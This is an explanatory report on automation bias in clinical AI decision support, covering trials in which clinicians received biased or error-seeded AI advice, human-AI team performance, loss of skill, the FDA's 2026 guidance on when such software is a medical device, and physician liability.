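Checking reduces errors only if r/f is greater than (1 − w)/w, where w is the share of outputs that are wrong, r is the share of wrong outputs the physician corrects, and f is the share of right outputs she replaces with wrong answers. This threshold is 9 when 10% of outputs are wrong and 49 when 2% are. If the software's error rate fell from 10% to 2% while r stayed at 50% and f at 5%, she would remove 10 of the 20 errors in 1,000 outputs and add 49 new ones.

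Counting errors treats them all as equally bad. If the 50 errors she catches include missed heart attacks and most of the 45 she adds lead only to a repeat blood test, her final say is worth far more than the net reduction of five errors. But a physician who rejects wrong advice doesn't always find the right answer herself.

### Deliberately biased models

In a study published in *JAMA* in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested how often clinicians accept wrong advice by deliberately giving them some. According to The Hospitalist, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states took a web survey about nine patients with acute respiratory failure. They saw each patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

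Clinicians assessed two cases without AI, six with an AI prediction and one with advice from a hypothetical colleague. According to AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024), three of the predictions came from systematically biased models. About half of the clinicians also saw an explanation of each prediction. Without AI, clinicians were right in 73% of their assessments. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points.

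| | Prediction only | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The researchers designed the explanations for the biased models to show plainly that the models relied entirely on parts of the X-ray that had nothing to do with the disease. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team expected clinicians to notice this and disregard the prediction, but the explanations had "seemingly no effect". Most of the lost accuracy came from clinicians accepting diagnoses the patients did not have.

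Bad advice lowered physicians' accuracy about four times as much as good advice raised it. Based on the results for predictions alone, the software would lower average accuracy if more than about one in five predictions came from a biased model. Even a model that is accurate on average can be wrong repeatedly for one group, as pulse oximeters are for some patients with dark skin. A physician who mostly treats that group gets bad advice much more often than average.

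### Planted errors in a language model's advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan that tested whether training protects physicians against wrong AI advice. The 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Between June and August 2025, each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o as well as their usual references. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

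Physicians offered error-free AI recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered recommendations with errors in three cases scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the other group. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, they lowered scores in those cases by about 28 points. Looking at the advice was optional, and about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

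The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none. It also included no untrained physicians. The course may have helped the participants catch some of the errors, but they clearly didn't catch all of them.

Agreement with wrong advice is also a poor measure of automation bias, because a difficult case can mislead the physician and the software in the same way. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured this overlap in errors. Thirteen Spanish family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients on a computer. An assistant ran during every consultation, but only in some did it display possible diagnoses to the physician as the conversation went on.

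When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, physicians who could see it gave the same diagnosis in 55.8% of cases, compared with 38.8% for physicians who could not see it. More than two thirds of the apparent deference would therefore probably have happened anyway, and the 17-point difference was not statistically significant. Across all consultations, the right diagnosis was among the physician's top three in 74.6% of cases with the assistant and 62.3% without it. However, the unassisted physicians could not look anything up, although they could in a real clinic. The study also lists Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant, among its affiliations.

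### Good advice left unused

Physicians also lose accuracy by ignoring correct advice from software. In the best-known example, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues recruited 50 American physicians in late 2023 and gave them an hour for up to six written cases based on real patients. All of them could use conventional references, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders who did not know which physicians had GPT-4 awarded points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps.

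Physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 points (−4 to 8). GPT-4 working alone scored 92%. Goh and colleagues had refined the instructions they gave the model, while the physicians wrote their own, so the physicians may not have seen answers as good. The result was much the same for physicians who used language models more than once a month, so experience with the models did not clearly increase the benefit.

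*First, do NOHARM* (2025) reports a randomised study in which physicians answered clinical consultations with help from a newer model, GPT-5.4. They improved modestly but still did worse than the leading models alone. Where they measurably used the assistant, they averaged only 1.8 exchanges with it, and they left many of its appropriate recommendations out of their answers. Because the physicians and the model made different mistakes, adding all of its recommendations to the physicians' own plans would have scored higher than either the physicians' actual answers or the assistant alone.

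Experts may be more likely to reject correct advice. epocrates cites a finding that people resisted algorithmic advice in 75% of studies, and that experts resisted it most strongly. In the calculation above, that resistance raises f, the share of correct outputs that the physician rejects.

### Whether the pair beats both partners

Experiments can test whether physicians do better with software than without it, or whether physicians and software together do better than either alone. These two comparisons are easy to confuse.

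Liu and colleagues analyzed 52 health care studies in a 2025 meta-analysis. Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors* reports that clinicians with AI performed seven percentage points better than clinicians alone, but that fewer than half of the teams outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone, and some did worse. Medical Economics quotes the review's conclusion that the teams did not outperform medical AI alone.

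Research outside medicine shows the same pattern. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments and found that people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. Their update, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), has 1,955 results. The average gain over people alone was 0.53 standard deviations, enough to move an average person to about the 70th percentile. Only 171 of the results could also be compared with AI alone, and in those, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Most studies therefore lack the comparison needed to tell whether a human check improves on the software.

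*Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) compared clinicians with AI, clinicians alone and the model alone, using 8,723 clinical readings, each by one clinician of one case. It scored probabilities with the formula 1 − (p − y)², where p is the stated chance of disease and y is 1 if the patient has it and 0 if not. A clinician who says 80% scores 0.96 if the disease is present and 0.36 if it is absent. In all six settings, clinicians with AI scored higher than clinicians alone and lower than the model alone. Some clinicians judged the same case more than once, so remembering it may have affected the results.

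A physician who adjusts her estimate part of the way towards the software's will usually end up with accuracy between the two. To beat both, she has to know when the software is likely to be wrong. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed the studies in the 2024 meta-analysis and attributes the poor results to experimental designs that gave too little attention to human learning. This is plausible, but hospitals don't always offer better opportunities to learn. For example, a physician finds out within the hour whether a potassium result was false, but may never find out whether she was right to dismiss a sepsis alert.

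Medical Economics reports the argument that physicians should be removed entirely from some decisions because, once software is reliably better than they are at a task, their double-checking tends to make the results worse. The arithmetic is right if the software really is better, but the evidence that it is better comes largely from cases that someone has already written up. On a ward, the physician supplies much of the information by examining the patient. Without her, the software would lack some of that information and nobody would check its output.

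A hospital may also care more about improving on its current practice than about outperforming the software alone. In MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening with 105,934 participants, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual double reading. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, adds that their reading workload fell by 44% and that specificity stayed the same. The trial did not test the software alone, but its result is good news for the women screened whether or not the software would have done better.

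### Own diagnosis first or AI first

To prevent over-reliance, many people first think of making the physician commit to a diagnosis before seeing the software's. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested whether the order matters with 70 American physicians, using the same six cases and scoring as Goh and colleagues.

Physicians pasted each case into a version of GPT-4 with custom instructions. One group read the model's diagnoses and suggestions for next steps before writing their own. The other group wrote their answers first, pasted them in with the case, and then kept or revised them. The system could also show where the physician's answers and the model's matched and differed, and criticise each diagnosis. The table gives median scores for the 2024 trial and mean scores for the 2026 trial.

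| | Physicians without AI | Physicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI first | 75% | 85% | 87% |
| Everett and colleagues, physician first | 75% | 82% | 87% |

Both orders produced better results than conventional references, which suggests that how physicians use a model matters as much as access to it. Sánchez concludes from Goh's trial alone that AI has not improved open-ended diagnosis. Everett's newer trial suggests otherwise, although its participants also had more experience with AI than Goh's.

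The overall difference between the two orders was not significant. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the physicians who saw the AI's answer first did 8.9% better (1.1 to 16). However, the researchers planted no errors in the AI's answers, and a physician who defers to a model that scores 87% will do well. The argument for physicians writing their own answer first is that it protects against wrong advice, but this trial was not designed to test that.

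Physicians wrote down their own answers before seeing the model's, so changes of mind were visible. After seeing the model's answer, they improved their score for the diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered it in 12. The advice was therefore about four times as likely to help as to harm, on cases where the software was usually right.

The physicians also influenced the model, even though it was instructed to disregard their answers. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when the physician answered first, and in 3% when the model answered first. As with a sepsis alert triggered by her own antibiotic order, the physician may mistake her own view for a second opinion. A system could avoid this by generating its answer before receiving hers and showing it only after she has finished.

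*Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* reports another finding from Liu and colleagues' meta-analysis, that teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one partner handed the case to the other. This is also evidence against requiring physicians always to finish their own assessment before seeing the AI's output.

When software alerts a physician by phone, she nearly always sees its output before she assesses the patient, since the alert is what brings her there. The wording can still leave her some room to form her own judgment. "Please review this patient" suggests less than "probable sepsis", and the American rules for stroke triage software also limit what it suggests, by forbidding it to mark the suspected clot on the scan.

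### Time pressure

Participants in these experiments had plenty of time by hospital standards. Goh's physicians took about 9 minutes per case, Everett's took 10 to 12, and the Pakistani trial allowed 12.5. A physician deciding whether to call the catheterisation team may have much less time, and a ward nurse in Copenhagen could expect another alert within about 13 minutes.

None of these trials randomised physicians to more or less time, so they can't show how much haste increases automation bias. Sánchez notes that vigilance declines with fatigue, interruption and heavy caseloads. A hurried physician would probably skip independent review before she skipped the decision, but she could then either follow the software or dismiss it. After six false alarms that night, she may well dismiss it.

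Advice also doesn't reliably save time that the physician could spend on checking. Physicians in Goh's study were not significantly faster with GPT-4, and the Spanish assistant lengthened consultations by 10.7%. Everett's physicians were 57 seconds faster per case when the AI's advice came first, but that difference could be due to chance.

### Loss of skill

Independent review also depends on physicians keeping their skills. The main evidence that they might lose those skills comes from a 2025 Polish study of colonoscopy, an examination in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. Sánchez describes a randomised trial of 685 patients in which the software raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%.

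The Polish researchers compared colonoscopies performed without the software before and after doctors began using it routinely. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. If this was a loss of skill, doctors working unaided would miss an adenoma in about 60 more patients per 1,000 than before.

The study's design is too weak to establish that. Nobody randomised doctors to use the software or not, the patients in the two periods may have differed in age or risk, and the doctors may have been busier in the later period. Sánchez calls the finding a signal from a single study and says the evidence does not establish how large or lasting such effects are. The study also doesn't show whether doctors who have lost practice at spotting growths on a screen resemble doctors who rely on software to interpret electrocardiograms.

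Even a modest loss of skill could matter. If the physician in the opening example came to reject only 40 of the 100 wrong outputs instead of 50, and still overrode 45 right ones, 105 errors would remain, more than the 100 that would result from accepting every output. Trainees may never acquire the skill at all. One consultant at the Royal Free worried about this happening to junior doctors who did not follow their own patients' results.

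### Remedies tested so far

Explanations of the AI's advice are the most commonly proposed remedy, but in Jabbour's experiment they did not keep a biased model from misleading clinicians. In the Pakistan experiment, training was not enough to protect physicians from wrong advice. Everett's structured comparison of the physician's and the AI's opinions improved scores, but no one has shown that it protects against errors deliberately planted in the AI's advice.

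The most encouraging test is a 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. In it, 72 AI-trained physicians worked on six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the advice for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, along with a traffic light and an accuracy rating for each piece of advice. The system calculated each rating by averaging the ratings of three language models from different families. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher (1.4 to 13.9) than those who did not.

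The trial can't separate the effect of the general warning from that of the traffic light. The planted errors may also have been easier for other models to detect than the mistakes that language models make on their own. If all the models have learned the same outdated treatment, for example, the light will be green even though the advice is wrong. In Nairobi, physicians found errors in a third of the treatment plans that had a green tick.

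Other remedies are still proposals. Everett and colleagues suggest that software should state well-calibrated confidence, so that about 80% of the diagnoses it rates as 80% likely are right. Sánchez recommends measuring clinicians' performance both with and without the software, which would at least reveal a loss of skill. Hospitals could also schedule some work without the software so that clinicians can practice, but those patients might get worse care.

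### From a written case to a phone on the ward

A written case contains most of what the physician needs, because someone has already asked the right questions and ordered the right tests. Everett and colleagues point out that this format may favour language models, which have been trained on many similar texts. Physicians can also check advice independently more easily with a written case than on a ward, where they may first have to find the patient, the chart and a computer. No physician in these experiments received the advice as an alert on a phone.

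The participants knew they were in a study, and their mistakes would not harm any patient. They had no reason to think about how jurors might view a decision to override the AI. In the Pakistani trial, half of the recommendations in one group contained errors. Real software is usually wrong less often, and a physician who has seen fifty correct readings in a row may check the next one less carefully.

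*Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians treating real patients under ordinary time limits caught most of a machine's incorrect diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, but accepted them in a quarter of cases. In 10%, this led to unnecessary drugs to control the rhythm or prevent clots.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no sign that physicians in a real clinic copied a model's assessments. A classifier could not reliably distinguish notes written with the chatbot's help from those written without it, but the result would have been the same if physicians had barely read the chatbot's output. The Kenyan trial found better notes without a clear improvement in patients' recovery, so higher-scoring notes may not mean better care. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that researchers usually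 measured short-term task performance rather than patient outcomes.

Researchers can use written cases to compare two ways of presenting advice and to show that a safeguard fails. If clinicians miss an absurd explanation while sitting at a screen with the X-ray in front of them, they will probably not do better on a phone in a corridor. But written cases can't predict how often a physician on call will follow a wrong alert, because on a ward she may never open it. To measure that, a hospital would have to record which alerts she opened, what she checked and what she decided, and then have physicians who had not seen the alerts determine each patient's diagnosis.

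## The US rule on when decision support is a medical device

American law exempts some decision support from regulation on the assumption that a clinician can check it. In December 2016, Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which removed several kinds of software from the legal definition of a medical device. If software is a device, its maker often needs the FDA's permission before selling it, as Viz.ai did for its stroke alerts. If it isn't, the maker can sell it without showing the agency any evidence that it works. (European law has its own duties.)

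The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out the agency's reading of the Act. The FDA issued this guidance on 29 January to replace its version of 6 January, which had replaced one from 2022. Guidance is not binding, so a company may argue for a different reading, but it would have to make that case to the FDA, which enforces the Act.

### The four criteria

Decision support is excluded from the definition of a device only if it meets all four of the Act's criteria. The examples below of decision support that fails a criterion come from the FDA.

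| | What the software must do | Software that fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a signal or pattern from a sensor system | Detects an irregular rhythm in an ECG waveform |
| 2 | Display, analyse or print medical information | Builds a 3D model of the airways from a CT scan |
| 3 | Support a health care professional or give her recommendations | Calculates an insulin dose for a patient |
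| 4 | Enable her to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely mainly on the software | Suggests follow-up after a mammogram without adequately disclosing its inputs |

"Health care professional" includes nurses, so the rule also covers ward alerts that never reach a physician. The criteria apply to each function separately, so if an app shows blood results and also analyses heart tracings, only the second function is a device.

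### Signals, patterns and medical information

The first two criteria separate raw measurements from finished results. In a potassium test, a laboratory machine measures an electrical or optical response in the blood sample. That response is a signal, and the software that turns it into a number is a device. The number is medical information, which other software may analyse without failing either criterion. Similarly, an ECG waveform is a pattern, but a report in which a cardiologist has written "atrial fibrillation" is medical information.

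A pattern consists of repeated measurements. One glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, while continuous readings from a glucose sensor under the skin are a pattern. Vital signs that a nurse takes at separate visits generally aren't a pattern. The FDA acknowledges a continuum between single and continuous sampling, and gives examples instead of setting a threshold in readings per day.

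The examples don't always make the boundary clear. Software can interpret a hospital patient's daily metabolic panel, a set of blood tests that includes potassium and creatinine, and suggest several options for fluids without being a medical device. But software that estimates the size of a heart attack from repeated troponin results over 24 hours is a device because it analyses a pattern. An American hospital that wanted to use the NHS kidney rule, which compares each new creatinine result with earlier ones, couldn't tell from these two examples whether software applying the rule would be a device.

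Medical information must also be accepted as relevant to the patient's care, based on sources such as clinical guidelines or peer-reviewed research. A risk calculator that uses blood pressure and smoking history meets this condition. If its maker adds genetic variants with no established link to the disease, the calculator becomes a device that the FDA intends to regulate.

### One recommendation or several

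Under the third criterion, software may inform or influence a clinician's decision but may not replace or direct her judgement. In 2022, the FDA took this to mean software should offer a list of options, so a tool that gave one specific answer failed the criterion. Developers responded by adding options even when only one was clinically appropriate, according to KevinMD's *FDA loosens AI oversight* (2026). The added options give the physician more to read and may include treatments that nobody would recommend.

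Since January 2026, the FDA has said it does not intend to enforce device requirements for software that recommends a single option when only that option is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other criteria. An example is software that recommends a particular antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. Under this policy, known as enforcement discretion, the software still counts as a device, so the agency could resume enforcing the requirements without a change in the law.

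The policy also leaves room for disagreement about when only one option is appropriate. For example, two good infectious-disease specialists might well choose different antibiotics for the same patient. The law firm Covington points out in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the FDA has not explained how developers should decide this.

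### What the clinician needs in order to check

The FDA recommends that makers meet the fourth criterion by explaining in plain language what the software is for, which patients it suits and what data it uses. They should also describe how they developed and tested the method, including who was in the data and how well the method performed, so that a clinician can judge whether the results apply to her patient. The output should flag anything unusual about the individual case, such as a missing blood result. These recommendations apply even if the method is a trade secret. The FDA also wants the most important information to come first so that the clinician is not overwhelmed.

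One of the agency's examples is software that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its maker trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 hospitals and clinics, and the physician has plenty of time to consider the advice. It still fails because she can't find out exactly which information it took from the record, whether the maker tested it on a separate set of patients, or which variables mattered most for her patient.

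The guidance mentions AI only in passing. At an online event on 11 March 2026, FDA official Aneesh Deoras said that software built on a large language model may meet the fourth criterion if it sufficiently enables independent review (FDA transcript, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, 2026). He did not say whether a fluent explanation from the model would be enough.

The rule requires software to make independent review possible but doesn't require clinicians to do the review, so a tool doesn't become a device because busy physicians never open the explanation. This is a weakness of the rule. In Jabbour's experiment, even plain explanations did little to stop clinicians from following biased models. DocNotes' *Clinical Decision Support* (2026) makes a similar criticism, calling the principle sound but warning that the quality of explanations will vary.

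### How the FDA treats urgency

Software for a critical, time-sensitive decision fails the fourth criterion because, in the FDA's view, a clinician is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis for its advice. The agency adds that automation bias increases when people must act urgently, because they can't adequately consider other information. The FDA also considers how much the software automates.

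Urgency can change the legal status of software that otherwise does much the same job. The FDA intends to enforce device requirements for the versions on the right, but not for those on the left.

| Not urgent | Urgent |
|---|---|
| Predicts a future cardiovascular event | Predicts one in the next 24 hours |
| Recommends care for chronic low back pain | Recommends care for acute back pain after an injury |
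| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death during surgery or the hospital stay from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate escalation |

In January, the FDA moved its discussion of automation bias and time-critical decisions from the third criterion to the fourth. Some commentators thought the agency had abandoned its earlier position. Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) said the FDA had removed the discussion and thereby expanded what software could do without being a device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) noted that the reference to automation bias had moved, and Covington concluded that the overall approach to urgent software had not changed.

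The FDA's drafting added to the confusion. The National Law Review noted that the 6 January text still stated in at least one place that time-critical software failed the third criterion. The FDA corrected this in the 29 January version. In March, the FDA's Danielle Faruq confirmed that urgency was now considered only under the fourth criterion, although many examples still cite the two criteria together.

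Software has to meet all four criteria, so urgency counts against it under either the third or the fourth, but considering urgency under the fourth has a firmer legal basis. Critics had complained that the Act's third criterion doesn't mention urgency, whereas lack of time is an obvious obstacle to the independent review required by the fourth. The move also limits the new enforcement discretion, which covers software that fails the third criterion by giving a single answer, but not software that fails the fourth. An urgent alert with only one appropriate answer therefore remains subject to regulation.

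### Five versions of one phone app

Suppose a company makes an app for physicians' phones and adds functions one at a time. The FDA's examples indicate how the agency would treat each function.

| What the app does | Device? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Shows a laboratory result | No | A separate exemption for displaying data |
| Suggests follow-up from a lung patient's daily step count | No, if it explains itself well enough | Criterion 4 |
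| Predicts admission for heart failure from daily wearable readings | Yes | Criterion 4 |
| Alerts on hourly oxygen and heart rate readings | Yes | Criterion 1 |
| Raises a sepsis alarm from information in the record | Yes | Criterion 4 |

The first version only displays a result, so the FDA doesn't count it as decision support. An alert about a dangerous result is harder to classify. The FDA accepts software that flags low potassium when a physician prescribes digoxin, a heart drug that is more dangerous when potassium is low. It gives no example of a phone alert for a potassium of 6.4, which is urgent but can be checked quickly by the physician.

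The second version uses the age and average daily steps of a patient with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and lists options such as an office visit, a breathing test or a chest scan. To pass, it has to show the physician the step count and its date, explain how it analyses the data, and compare the patient with similar people. It also has to warn about missing days or large day-to-day variation. The physician can then work out whether the patient's steps fell because he left his phone at home.

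The third version reads heart rate, oxygen saturation and blood pressure once a day. The FDA says it fails the third or fourth criterion because it gives a specific output and supports a time-critical decision. The agency also says readers can assume an example meets any criterion it doesn't mention, so daily readings from a wearable apparently count as medical information. The urgency decides the outcome because it rules out enforcement discretion for the single output. This seems strict, since heart failure often worsens over several days and a physician might have hours to look at the readings.

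The fourth version fails the first criterion because it takes hourly readings and so analyses a pattern. It would be a device even if the decision were not urgent. The same applies to software that checks a glucose sensor every 30 minutes and notifies the clinician of possible low blood sugar. These examples suggest that readings start to count as a pattern at some frequency between once a day and once an hour, at least for vital signs.

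The sepsis alarm can be a device even if it uses ordinary medical information from the record, because it detects a life-threatening condition and supports an urgent decision. A company can't avoid device status by having someone else analyze the raw signals. The FDA gives the example of software that looks for a possible heart attack using blood results and ST-segment changes already written in an ECG report. That software is a device for the same reason as the sepsis alarm, even though it doesn't analyze the ECG waveform itself.

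### Responsibility for an alert that nobody has time to check

Suppose a physician gets a sepsis alarm at 3 a.m. for a patient on another floor. By the FDA's reasoning, she is unlikely to have time to check how the software reached its conclusion. She is still responsible for whether she orders antibiotics or stays with the patient in front of her. It seems unfair to hold her responsible for acting on a conclusion that the FDA assumes she is unlikely to have time to check.

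The unfairness is smaller than it looks, because checking the software and checking the patient are different tasks. In ten minutes the physician can measure the patient's blood pressure, find out whether he is confused and look for a source of infection, but she can't find out whether the maker tested the model on patients like him. If the FDA has authorised the alarm, its reviewers have already looked at that evidence, so she can concentrate on the patient.

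The best argument for the rule is that when a clinician can't review the software at the moment of decision, someone with more time and data should do it beforehand. A physician who sees a dozen sepsis alerts a month couldn't estimate their sensitivity anyway, but Bayesian Health had to test its flag on thousands of hospital visits to get clearance. The rule also spares makers of preventive-care reminders and drug-interaction warnings the cost of a review, and it gives them a reason to explain their software.

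However, a physician can't assume that an alert on her phone is correct just because the FDA authorised the software. Most of the flags in Bayesian Health's test were false alarms, so she still has to examine the patient. The FDA also relies on clinicians to check alerts. It treats urgent software as a device because clinicians lack time to check it, but it authorised Viz.ai's stroke alerts partly on the understanding that a specialist would look at the scan before treating anyone. Relying on that check is reasonable for a scan, because the specialist can see the artery, but it would be less reassuring for a risk score that a physician can't confirm at the bedside.

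The rule also gives too little weight to how long a check takes. A nurse can check the SCREEN trial's simple bedside alert in seconds, but that alert and a neural network with dozens of inputs both closely match the FDA's example of a device, because both are sepsis alarms. Correct alerts from Epic's second sepsis model typically came more than an hour before doctors' first orders, which is more time than many physicians have for non-urgent decisions.

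Deoras's answers in March suggest that the FDA may be more flexible than its examples imply. He said that the Act has no explicit exemption for alarms and alerts, but that an alert may fall outside the definition of a device if its recommendation meets all four criteria, including that the clinician has enough time to consider its basis. Use in acute care or on intensive care patients doesn't by itself make software a device. He said a 24-hour cardiovascular prediction fails because the clinician would not have enough time, but that not every prediction of harm within 24 hours fails. Neither he nor the guidance specifies how much time is enough, and Covington criticises the FDA for leaving "time critical" undefined.

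### Alerts that escape the rule in practice

The four criteria apply regardless of who built the software, so a hospital's own sepsis alarm fails them just as a company's does. But a hospital that writes an alarm for its own wards lacks the strong reason to approach the FDA that a company has when it wants to sell one. Critics can therefore object that the rule works mainly for products whose makers seek the FDA's permission.

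The sepsis systems lend some support to this objection. COMPOSER, which a university built for its own hospitals, and Epic's widely used model both resemble the FDA's example of a regulated sepsis alarm, at least where the hospital turns on alerts, but neither was on the list of authorised sepsis software in mid-June 2026.

Their absence doesn't prove that anyone broke the law. The list covers only one category of product, the guidance isn't binding, and the developers might argue that clinicians have time to review the alerts. Strict enforcement could also do harm if hospitals turned off simple, useful alarms because they couldn't afford an FDA application. Still, the FDA probably hasn't reviewed every urgent alert on a physician's phone.

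A developer can also make an urgent tool look less urgent, for example by removing the alarm from its sepsis software and showing the same score in a column beside each patient's name. Deoras said in March that a risk score for hospital patients could fall under enforcement discretion if it meets every criterion except the third. The company might say the score isn't meant for urgent decisions, but a nurse who sees a 90% risk of sepsis will hurry anyway. Regulators would do better to look at how hospital staff use the score than to rely on the company's description.

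### Wearables sold for wellness

On 6 January the FDA also revised its guidance on general wellness products, which covers low-risk products for purposes such as fitness and sleep. Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* describes the revision as a response to the rapid growth of wearables. According to KevinMD, non-invasive devices that report blood pressure, oxygen saturation or glucose-related signals may now stay outside device regulation if their makers market them only for wellness and make no claims about diagnosis or treatment. ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices* adds that the devices must not have features that could imply diagnosis, thresholds or medical management.

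A watch may therefore show its owner an oxygen saturation of 89% after a mountain hike without FDA review of its accuracy. If he sends his physician a week of such readings, they look much like those from a hospital oximeter, so she has to ask what produced them. An app that analysed the hourly readings and alerted her to signs of deterioration would be a medical device, even if the watch's maker marketed the watch for fitness.

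### Later FDA action

In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which produces text or images. The agency's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes the paper as a request for comments, due by 19 October, not draft guidance or a policy change. The paper proposes assessing risk by what the software does, from giving information to acting autonomously, and by how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. MedTech Dive reports that one example of the lowest-risk activity is a score that predicts a future cardiovascular event.

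Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the discussion paper does not settle which functions are devices. The January guidance therefore still applies. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency asked whether software that carries out several steps by itself needs extra oversight because people have fewer opportunities to review it. Such software could fail the fourth criterion even when nothing is urgent, if the physician sees only the result of a long series of steps.

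MedTech Dive also reports that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. Two tools that may reach the market, from Cognita and Aidoc, draft chest X-ray findings for a radiologist to review, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. In 2026, both received a designation that speeds up development and review but does not permit sale. Because they analyse images, they fail the first criterion even if a radiologist carefully checks the draft. Blankenship (2026), in *FDA Sets New Rules for AI Software That Flags Possible Heart Conditions*, reports that the FDA has also placed such software in Class II, the middle of its three risk classes.

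Groups representing health care providers want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports their argument that the makers are best equipped to evaluate the tools. Although the FDA's reasoning about urgent software doesn't relieve a physician of examining the patient, it supports the groups' argument, since a physician with no time to review an alert can't evaluate the model behind it either.

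## Liability when a physician follows or ignores the software

In the United States, a patient who sues over a missed diagnosis generally has to prove that the physician fell below the standard of care and that this caused an injury. AI advice doesn't change this test, but the physician may argue that she reasonably relied on the software, or the patient may argue that the physician ignored a correct warning.

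Three law professors, Price, Gerke and Cohen, published the best-known analysis of these arguments in *JAMA* in 2019. They sorted cases by whether the software recommended standard care, whether that recommendation was correct, and whether the physician followed it. Their example was the dose of a cancer drug, but the same scheme applies to diagnosis.

### One missed heart attack

Suppose a man of 50 comes to an emergency department with chest pain that has since eased, and his first ECG shows no ST elevation. Assume the standard of care is to wait for a troponin result and repeat the ECG, and that calling the catheterisation team immediately would fall outside it. An app on the physician's phone reads the ECG and advises her either to wait or to call the team.

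| App's advice | Artery | Physician | What happens to the patient | Is she liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | Open | Waits | No harm | No |
| Wait | Open | Calls the team | Needless procedure | Probably, if it injures him |
| Wait | Blocked | Waits | Missed heart attack | Probably not |
| Wait | Blocked | Calls the team | Early treatment | No |
| Call the team | Blocked | Calls the team | Early treatment | No |
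| Call the team | Blocked | Waits | Missed heart attack | Probably not |
| Call the team | Open | Calls the team | Needless procedure | Probably, if it injures him |
| Call the team | Open | Waits | No harm | No |

The app's advice has no effect on the physician's liability. If she waits, she has followed the standard of care and is probably not liable, even if the artery turns out to be blocked. If she calls the team and the procedure injures a patient who didn't need it, she could be liable even if the app recommended the call. According to Ridley's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*, Price and colleagues therefore concluded that the safest legal use of medical AI was as a "confirmatory tool" for existing decisions.

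This is a bad incentive if the software is good, because following the advice would be much better for patients but slightly raise the physician's risk of liability. Suppose the app advises calling the catheterization team for 100 such patients, and half of them have a blocked artery. If the physician follows the advice every time, 50 patients get early treatment and 50 have a needless angiogram, which might seriously injure one of them. If she waits every time, the 50 with a blocked artery are treated late, but she probably isn't liable to any of them.

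The scheme makes ignoring an alert look safer than it is, because a physician rarely has to choose between only following it and ignoring it. After a warning, she can repeat the tracing within minutes, do a bedside ultrasound or call the cardiologist. These are all ordinary care, and an expert witness could well testify that a competent physician would have done at least one of them. Waiting protects her only if she does what a careful physician would do in the meantime.

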